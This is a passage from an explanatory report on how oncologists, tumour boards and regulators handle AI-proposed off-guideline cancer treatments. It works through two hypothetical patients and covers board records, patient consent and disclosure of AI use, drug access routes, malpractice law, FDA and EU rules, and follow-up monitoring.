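| Dissent | One oncologist favours supportive care alone, because growth on oxaliplatin makes benefit too unlikely |
| What would change the decision | A reversion mutation, a trial place, new trial results or a clear decline in B's fitness |
| Responsibility | Named oncologist and a date for review |

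The dissent belongs in the record because B may share the dissenting oncologist's view of the odds. Without it, the next doctor would see only "board recommends olaparib" and might assume that everyone had agreed. The date matters because Bando and colleagues warn that advice can become outdated when boards in Japan discuss each patient only once and new drugs or trials appear afterwards.

The colorectal board can keep its record for A short, confirming the stage and the chemotherapy plan, noting the AI's proposal and giving the reason for rejecting it.

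### Urgent cases and hospitals without a molecular board

Aldea and colleagues advise boards to meet often enough to discuss a result within 14 days of receiving it. Half of the Dutch boards met weekly and half every two weeks, but the Canadian bile-duct board meets only monthly. Preparation is one obstacle to meeting more often. Bando and colleagues cite a survey in which leading Japanese hospitals reported about 35 hours of work before a meeting.

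Waiting can lead to more deaths when a cure is possible. *Association Between Time to Initiation of Adjuvant Chemotherapy and Survival in Colorectal Cancer* (Biagi, Raphael and colleagues, 2011) pooled observational studies and found that each four-week delay was associated with a 14% higher death rate. If delay caused all of that increase, a two-week wait would raise the death rate by about 7%. For someone with a 25% risk of dying within five years, that is about 1.4 extra deaths per 100 people. The true effect may be smaller, because patients who start late have often had complications after surgery.

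Patient A had surgery five weeks ago, and doctors usually aim to start chemotherapy within about eight weeks of surgery. A's oncologist should keep the planned start date whether or not the board has discussed encorafenib. Patient B's cancer is incurable, but waiting still carries a risk, because B could become too ill for olaparib or a trial within weeks. Supportive care, the trial search and the blood test can begin before the board meets.

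If a patient can't wait for the next meeting, the oncologist can phone a specialist in that cancer and, for a genetic match, a molecular pathologist. Those two roles are indispensable, according to the consensus. They can record their advice the same day and take the case to the full board later. If the oncologist can't reach them, it is safer to give standard treatment when one exists, because urgency does not make an unchecked AI proposal more likely to be right. Japan has introduced a faster review for cases in which every recommendation has top-level evidence and nobody suspects an inherited cancer, but B would meet neither condition.

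Hospitals without a molecular board can refer cases to another hospital's board or a national one. Seven of the eight Dutch boards reviewed cases from other hospitals, and four let outside specialists join by video. *Improving public cancer care by implementing precision medicine in Norway* describes a national board that meets online with the patient's own doctor. The doctor's presence is useful because a remote board can't see how ill the patient is.

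Patients often don't receive the treatment a board recommends. *Critical evaluation of molecular tumour board outcomes* reports that doctors at one German centre carried out 47 of 125 molecular board recommendations (38%). In *Determinants Affecting the Clinical Implementation of a Molecularly Informed Molecular Tumor Board*, 44 of 139 patients with a recommendation (32%) received the recommended treatment. B's oncologist should therefore ask the board for a fallback as well as a first choice, and find out before the meeting whether B could obtain olaparib.

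## Consent, access, legal responsibility and follow-up

A tumour board can recommend an unconventional treatment, but the patient decides whether to have it. The oncologist has to obtain the drug and is responsible for the choice. Before treatment starts, the oncologist and patient should agree on when they would stop it.

### What to tell the patient

The oncologist should begin with a recommendation, then explain the standard option and what the patient would lose by forgoing it. The oncologist should also cover the evidence for the alternative, the gaps in that evidence, the AI's part in the decision, and when treatment would stop. Numbers out of 100 are easier to follow than hazard ratios, and the patient should be told which numbers come from trials and which are estimates.

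The conversation with Patient A is mostly about chemotherapy, which raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 15 percentage points but causes several months of side effects and possibly lasting nerve damage. The oncologist doesn't have to offer encorafenib, because nobody has shown that the drug alone prevents colon cancer from returning after surgery. If A already knows about the AI's proposal, the oncologist can explain why the checks ruled it out.

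Patient B can choose between supportive care alone, supportive care with olaparib, and a trial if one is open. The oncologist could explain that olaparib might help about one person in five in B's position, and that this estimate relies on a group of only 13 people with ovarian cancer. If the drug worked, it would probably add months rather than years. Nausea, tiredness and anaemia are common, and a small number of people develop leukaemia or a related bone marrow disease. B should also know that one oncologist on the board favoured supportive care alone, and that B would not lose any other care by refusing olaparib.

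B's oncologist can briefly explain that a language model proposed olaparib after searching the literature, that its answer contained errors, and that the recommendation now rests on evidence the oncologist and the board have checked. Saying "The AI found a drug for you" would be misleading, because it suggests that the model calculated B's chances.

Some doctors also have a legal duty to disclose their use of AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's records. Elsewhere the duty is often unclear, but most oncologists in a survey by Hantel and colleagues favoured asking for consent. Telling the patient takes little time, and a patient who learns about the AI later may wonder whether the doctor left out anything else.

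B won't get much from the board's own report. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes such reports as largely inaccessible to lay readers, and busy doctors struggle to find time to write plain summaries. A language model could draft one for B's oncologist to correct. The draft needs as much care as the original proposal, because confusing the disease control rate with the response rate would undermine B's consent.

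#### How patients feel about AI

Many patients accept AI in their care, with reservations. Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 people at clinics affiliated with a New York cancer centre in late 2024 for *Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*. The table shows the share who were comfortable with AI in each part of their care.

| Use of AI | Comfortable |
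|---|---|
| Screening | 80.2% |
| Exercise advice | 78.2% |
| Diet advice | 74.8% |
| Advice on herbs and supplements | 72.4% |
| Diagnosis | 70.4% |
| Managing symptoms | 67.5% |
| Planning treatment | 64.8% |
| Prognosis | 61.5% |

About half of respondents (49.7%) were at least somewhat concerned about AI in their care. Their most common worries were losing human contact with doctors (49.1%) and medical errors (47.9%). Among people who used AI applications every week, 30% were concerned, compared with 53.6% of the others. Familiarity with AI may reduce worry, or less worried people may use it more.

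These figures probably overstate comfort among cancer patients in general. All the respondents were attending one centre's clinics, where they answered on an iPad, and more than three-quarters had a college degree. The researchers also asked about AI in general rather than AI that disagrees with a guideline. A patient who is happy for a doctor to use AI in planning has not agreed to an off-label drug, and about a third of respondents were not comfortable even with that use of AI. The high figure for herbs and supplements is a reason to ask every patient what they take, because patients may not realise that a supplement could interfere with treatment.

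### When the patient brings a chatbot's suggestion

Patients often suggest treatments themselves. In Pharmacy Times' *Respecting Patient Curiosity in the Age of AI* (2026), the oncology pharmacist Gaity Fair warns that a curt dismissal can damage trust and push people towards unsupervised treatment. She recommends asking what the patient has heard and what appeals to them, acknowledging their effort before explaining the evidence, and offering a safe next step. This advice comes from her experience, not from a trial comparing ways to respond, but it takes little effort to follow.

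The first few questions often reveal the worry behind a patient's interest in a treatment. A patient who asks about fenbendazole may fear recurrence or feel guilty about not trying everything. The oncologist should also ask whether the patient has already started taking anything, and ask to see the whole chatbot conversation. In an interview for ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, the oncologist Miriam Koopman explains that a patient who enters partial or unclear information may get a misleading answer.

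An oncologist can say "I'm glad you showed me this" without endorsing the treatment, but "it might be worth a try" is a medical opinion that needs evidence. The oncologist can explain which parts of the AI's answer are correct, which are wrong and what it left out, and give a clear recommendation. For fenbendazole, Fair would explain that no regulator has approved it for cancer and that it may damage the bone marrow, which could prevent the patient from having effective chemotherapy later.

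Suppose Patient A had brought the encorafenib proposal. The oncologist could agree that encorafenib helps some people with metastatic disease and explain why that result does not apply after surgery. The oncologist would then start chemotherapy on time and refer A to the trial of targeted drugs given after chemotherapy.

A might still refuse chemotherapy. Adults who can understand and weigh the decision may refuse any treatment. However, they cannot oblige a doctor to prescribe one the doctor considers inappropriate, as the English Court of Appeal confirmed in Burke v General Medical Council (2005). A's oncologist should make sure A understands the benefit lost by refusing, offer a second opinion within days, and book another appointment while chemotherapy could still be of full benefit. The oncologist should also make it easy for A to come back without embarrassment, since that makes a return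 more likely.

### Routes to the drug

If a patient and oncologist choose a drug outside its approved use, they have up to four ways to get it in the United States. The options depend mainly on whether the drug is already on sale.

| Route | Oversight | Who usually pays | Delay | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Regulator and ethics committee | Sponsor for the trial drug, insurer for routine care | Often weeks of screening; the trial may be full | The most, because researchers follow a protocol and count every patient |
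| Off-label prescription | The doctor, sometimes with a hospital committee | Insurer if it accepts the evidence, otherwise the patient | Days if the patient pays; longer if the insurer has to approve | Usually nothing, unless the doctor reports the result |
| Expanded access | FDA and an ethics committee; the company must agree | Often the company, which may charge its direct costs with the FDA's permission | Hours in an emergency; otherwise days to weeks | Some safety data, occasionally evidence of benefit |
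| Right-to-try | The doctor and the company | Company or patient; insurers don't have to pay | However long the company takes to agree | Little beyond the company's annual summary to the FDA |

Expanded access lets seriously ill patients have an experimental drug outside a trial when they have no comparable alternative and cannot join a trial. The FDA allows about 99% of requests, so refusal by the drug company is usually the greater obstacle. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening diseases ask a company for an experimental drug without the FDA's permission, provided the drug has completed a phase I trial. The company can still refuse, so the law leaves the usual obstacle in place.

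Right-to-try also gives patients less protection than expanded access. No ethics committee has to review the plan. The Act shields the company and the doctor from liability except for serious misconduct such as recklessness or gross negligence, and it restricts how the FDA may use a patient's outcome when reviewing the drug. A patient who qualifies for both routes should normally prefer expanded access.

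Patient B cannot use right-to-try for olaparib, because the Act covers only drugs that the FDA has not approved for any use. Expanded access is unnecessary, since a doctor can already prescribe olaparib. That leaves B with a trial or an off-label prescription. A trial such as TAPUR, which tests drugs off-label, would combine some of the advantages of both.

Whether an off-label prescription is practical may depend on who will pay for it. Medicare covers off-label cancer drugs when a recognised reference list, such as NCCN's, supports the use, and many private insurers follow a similar rule. In England, doctors can prescribe off-label, but the National Health Service may not fund the drug. B's oncologist could apply for individual funding, but would have to show that B is clinically exceptional among people with the same condition. A mutation that many other patients share may not be enough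 to show this.

Applications like these take clinicians time, and a language model can help with the paperwork. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives the example of a doctor who uses a secure, hospital-approved model to draft a referral letter, then corrects it, adds the clinical details and signs it. The same approach would suit a letter to an insurer, as long as the oncologist checks every claim about the evidence, because an inflated response rate could get B the drug on false grounds.

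### Who is liable when the patient comes to harm

In American malpractice law, a doctor is liable for harm caused by care that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty. The rules vary by state, and juries often decide disputed cases after hearing medical experts. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how malpractice law would apply to AI advice. They considered the combinations of three factors: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

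| AI's advice | Right for the patient? | Doctor's choice | Result | Liability likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Harm | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Harm | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Harm | Yes |
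| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

Doctors are likely to be liable in only two of the eight situations, both of which involve a doctor departing from standard care and a patient being harmed. A doctor who gives standard care would probably not be liable, even if the AI had correctly proposed something better. According to MedTech Dive, this gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they already planned, which could deny patients a benefit if the AI performs better than they do.

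Price and colleagues were predicting what courts would do, with little case law on medical AI to draw on. They expected the law to change slowly. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they held doctors liable for ignoring AI advice.

The proposal for Patient A belongs in the seventh row of the table. An oncologist who gave encorafenib instead of chemotherapy would struggle to defend the decision if the cancer returned, and pointing to the AI would not help much. The table fits Patient B less well, because no standard anticancer drug remains. A court would have to decide whether a competent oncologist could reasonably have offered olaparib, and the guideline passage, the board's record and B's consent would all be useful evidence.

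#### What mock jurors decided

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) tested how the public would judge a doctor's decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. They showed each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each, an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

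When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less liable if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors. This finding partly contradicts the table, where standard care protects the doctor whatever the AI advised. A replication in a civil-law country, where malpractice cases do not go to juries, found the same pattern, and doctors judged more leniently than laypeople.

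Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is unlikely to discourage the use of AI in precision medicine and may even encourage it. Their online survey offers limited support for that conclusion, because real jurors hear experts explain the standard of care and then deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. The result also does not justify a doctor's following nonstandard advice, since participants judged a brief scenario without evidence about whether the advice was sound.

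Sara Gerke, who worked on the 2019 analysis, was still cautious in 2025. She told Medical Economics that the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's judgement, though jurors may eventually see following its advice as the reasonable choice. Using AI this way would protect an oncologist from liability in most cases, but it offers little help with a patient like B, who has no standard drug for it to confirm.

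Two later experiments concerned radiologists who missed a finding on a scan. In the first, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected what the radiologist missed (Medicine@Brown, 2025). When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

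The second experiment compared two ways for a radiologist to use AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. In the other, the radiologist read it alone and then again with the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading.

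An oncologist who writes a plan before consulting the AI is acting similarly to the careful radiologist, and the date on the plan would show that it came first. The comparison is imperfect because reading a scan differs from choosing a drug. More than half of the jurors also still found fault with the careful radiologist.

Doctors may not be the only defendants. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also affects which tools hospitals adopt and which ones developers create. Most of the oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues thought developers should bear some legal responsibility, but a developer that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice will probably dispute that.

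### How English law differs

English negligence law allows for more than one acceptable medical practice. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Bolitho (1997) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. Some American states similarly protect doctors who use a treatment supported by a respectable minority of their profession.

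An AI's answer does not count as a body of medical opinion, even if the model gives it repeatedly. B's oncologist could point to the ESMO guideline and to specialists who would offer olaparib, but A's oncologist would struggle to find any specialist who would give encorafenib instead of chemotherapy.

English courts have also allowed untested treatment when a patient had no good alternative. In Simms v Simms (2002), two young people were dying of a rare brain disease, variant CJD, and could not decide for themselves. The judge allowed doctors to give them a drug that nobody had tested in people for that disease, and said that the Bolam test should not hold back medical progress. This reasoning could support treating a patient in B's position, but not one who would give up a good chance of cure.

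The two countries also differ on what doctors must disclose. About half of American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient, and the rest by what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's Montgomery ruling (2015) requires doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, or that the doctor should realise matters to this particular patient. Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives.

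McCulloch (2023) held that the doctor decides which alternative treatments are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would agree. An oncologist in England therefore does not have to offer patient A encorafenib simply because an AI named it. If the oncologist considers both olaparib and supportive care reasonable for patient B, the oncologist must tell B about both.

Patients also have to prove that the departure caused their loss, which can be hard in cancer. Suppose 67 of 100 people like A would survive with chemotherapy and 52 without it. Chemotherapy would save 15 of the 48 who would otherwise die, or 31%. Since that is below 50%, a court could find that A would probably have died even with chemotherapy.

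The House of Lords rejected a claim for this reason in Gregg v Scott (2005), in which a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Some American states, including Massachusetts, allow compensation for the lost chance itself. The same departure could therefore lead to damages in Boston but not in London, so an oncologist can't judge the quality of a treatment decision by its legal risk. A medical regulator could still discipline the doctor in either place.

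### Regulation and professional guidance

#### The FDA's guidance on decision support

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance, explains which software qualifies. It has to meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
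- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA used to insist that exempt software offer a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". A tool that recommended only olaparib for B might not qualify, because supportive care is also reasonable.

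Unconventional proposals fit the exemption poorly for another reason. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists software that the FDA still treats as a device, including programs that predict a patient's response to treatment and programs that do not draw on "well-understood and accepted sources", which include clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A system that recommends a drug because of a new simulation, such as UCL's, would be hard to exempt. The ArteraAI test analyses biopsy images, so it fails the first criterion.

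How the guidance applies to general-purpose chatbots is less clear. Covington notes that it does not address AI directly and contains no new policy on tools for patients. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists an FDA example of software that drafts a treatment plan for a person with cognitive impairment, for a clinician to review and finalise. The FDA would not enforce device rules against that software unless it also analysed brain scans. A language model could produce such a plan, but its stated reasons may not be how it reached its answer, and the example does not settle whether a clinician can adequately review the basis of the answer in that case.

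More specific rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI, asking for views on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). By early November, it had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). None of this changes the oncologist's duty to the patient. An exemption does not show that a tool's advice is accurate, because the FDA does not review exempt software.

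#### The EU AI Act

The European Union has postponed its strictest duties for medical AI. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027. A device already on the market by August 2028 will generally be exempt from the new duties unless its developer significantly changes its design.

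Medical AI is still regulated during the delay. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that these products must comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules as well as Europe's medical device regulations, and the device regulations already apply. Since August 2026, developers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But a general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not intend for medical use usually falls outside the device rules, even if an oncologist uses it to choose a drug.

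#### ESMO's guidance on language models

*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), known as ELCAP, is the work of 20 experts who reviewed the literature and agreed on their advice through rounds of voting. It distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of hospital records.

According to ESMO (2025), chatbots for patients should complement clinical care and operate under supervision, with a clear way to reach a professional. Decision-support tools for clinicians need formal validation, openly stated limits and a human accountable for each decision. Clinicians should also know when background systems are operating, because a summary written by one could contain an error that misleads the next AI to use it.

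Neither Patient A's chatbot nor Patient B's search tool appears to meet the standard for clinicians' tools, because nobody has validated them for proposing departures from guidelines. ELCAP is expert opinion and covers assistants that work under human oversight. ESMO deferred guidance on AI agents that act without being prompted.

### Following up Patient B

Suppose the search finds no open trial, the blood test finds no reversion mutation, and B chooses olaparib. B and the oncologist should agree on the follow-up plan before B takes the first tablet, because it is harder to agree on a reason to stop once someone has begun to hope a drug is working.

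The baseline scan should take place in the four weeks before the first dose, because an older scan could make the drug look less effective than it is. Suppose B's measured tumours totalled 50 mm on the last FOLFOX scan and grew to 60 mm while B waited for the blood test and funding. If they still measured 60 mm after eight weeks on olaparib, comparison with the old scan would show 20% growth, even though they had not grown during treatment.

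Trials usually define progression as a new tumour, or as an increase of at least 20% and at least 5 mm from the smallest total recorded since baseline. If that smallest total was 60 mm, progression would mean a total of at least 72 mm. A total of 66 mm at eight weeks would count as stable disease, and B could reasonably continue if the side effects were mild. The earlier scans help here too, because it is a more hopeful sign when tumours stop growing after growing quickly than when they have always grown slowly.

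The plan below is an illustration, and B's oncologist should adapt it to the current prescribing information.

| When | What to do | Reason to pause, change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | CT scan; blood count, kidney and liver tests; tumour marker CA 19-9; weight, ECOG status and symptoms; review of all medicines | Don't start until blood counts have recovered from FOLFOX and the clarithromycin course has ended |
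| Week 1 | Phone call about nausea, tiredness and missed doses | Treat nausea early; lower the dose if side effects persist |
| Weeks 2 and 4, then monthly | Blood count and kidney function; ask about breathlessness | Pause for severe anaemia or low counts; pause and investigate new breathlessness |
| Week 8 | First CT scan and a decision about whether to continue | Stop if the cancer has progressed, or if B finds the burden too great |
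| Every 8 weeks after that | CT scan and the same decision | As at week 8 |
| At any time | Appointment if B becomes much less well | Stop if B spends most of the day in bed and the decline is unlikely to reverse |

Breathlessness needs prompt attention because it could come from anaemia, an infection, a blood clot, B's lung metastases or inflammation of the lungs, a rare and sometimes fatal effect of olaparib. A rise in CA 19-9 alone may justify an earlier scan but is not a reason to stop olaparib, since a blocked bile duct can also raise it. If blood counts stay low after several weeks without the drug, B should see a blood specialist. Supportive care continues however the tumour responds.

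The oncologist should enter B's case in a registry before treatment starts, with B's permission. If doctors register patients only after seeing the result, they are more likely to remember the successes. The hospital's molecular board can keep the record if no outside registry accepts off-label cases. The entry should include the details in the board's record, along with the dose, scan results, side effects, and when and why treatment stopped. If B dies before the first scan, the oncologist should record that too. The oncologist should also report serious side effects to the drug regulator, through MedWatch in the United States or the Yellow Card scheme in the United Kingdom.
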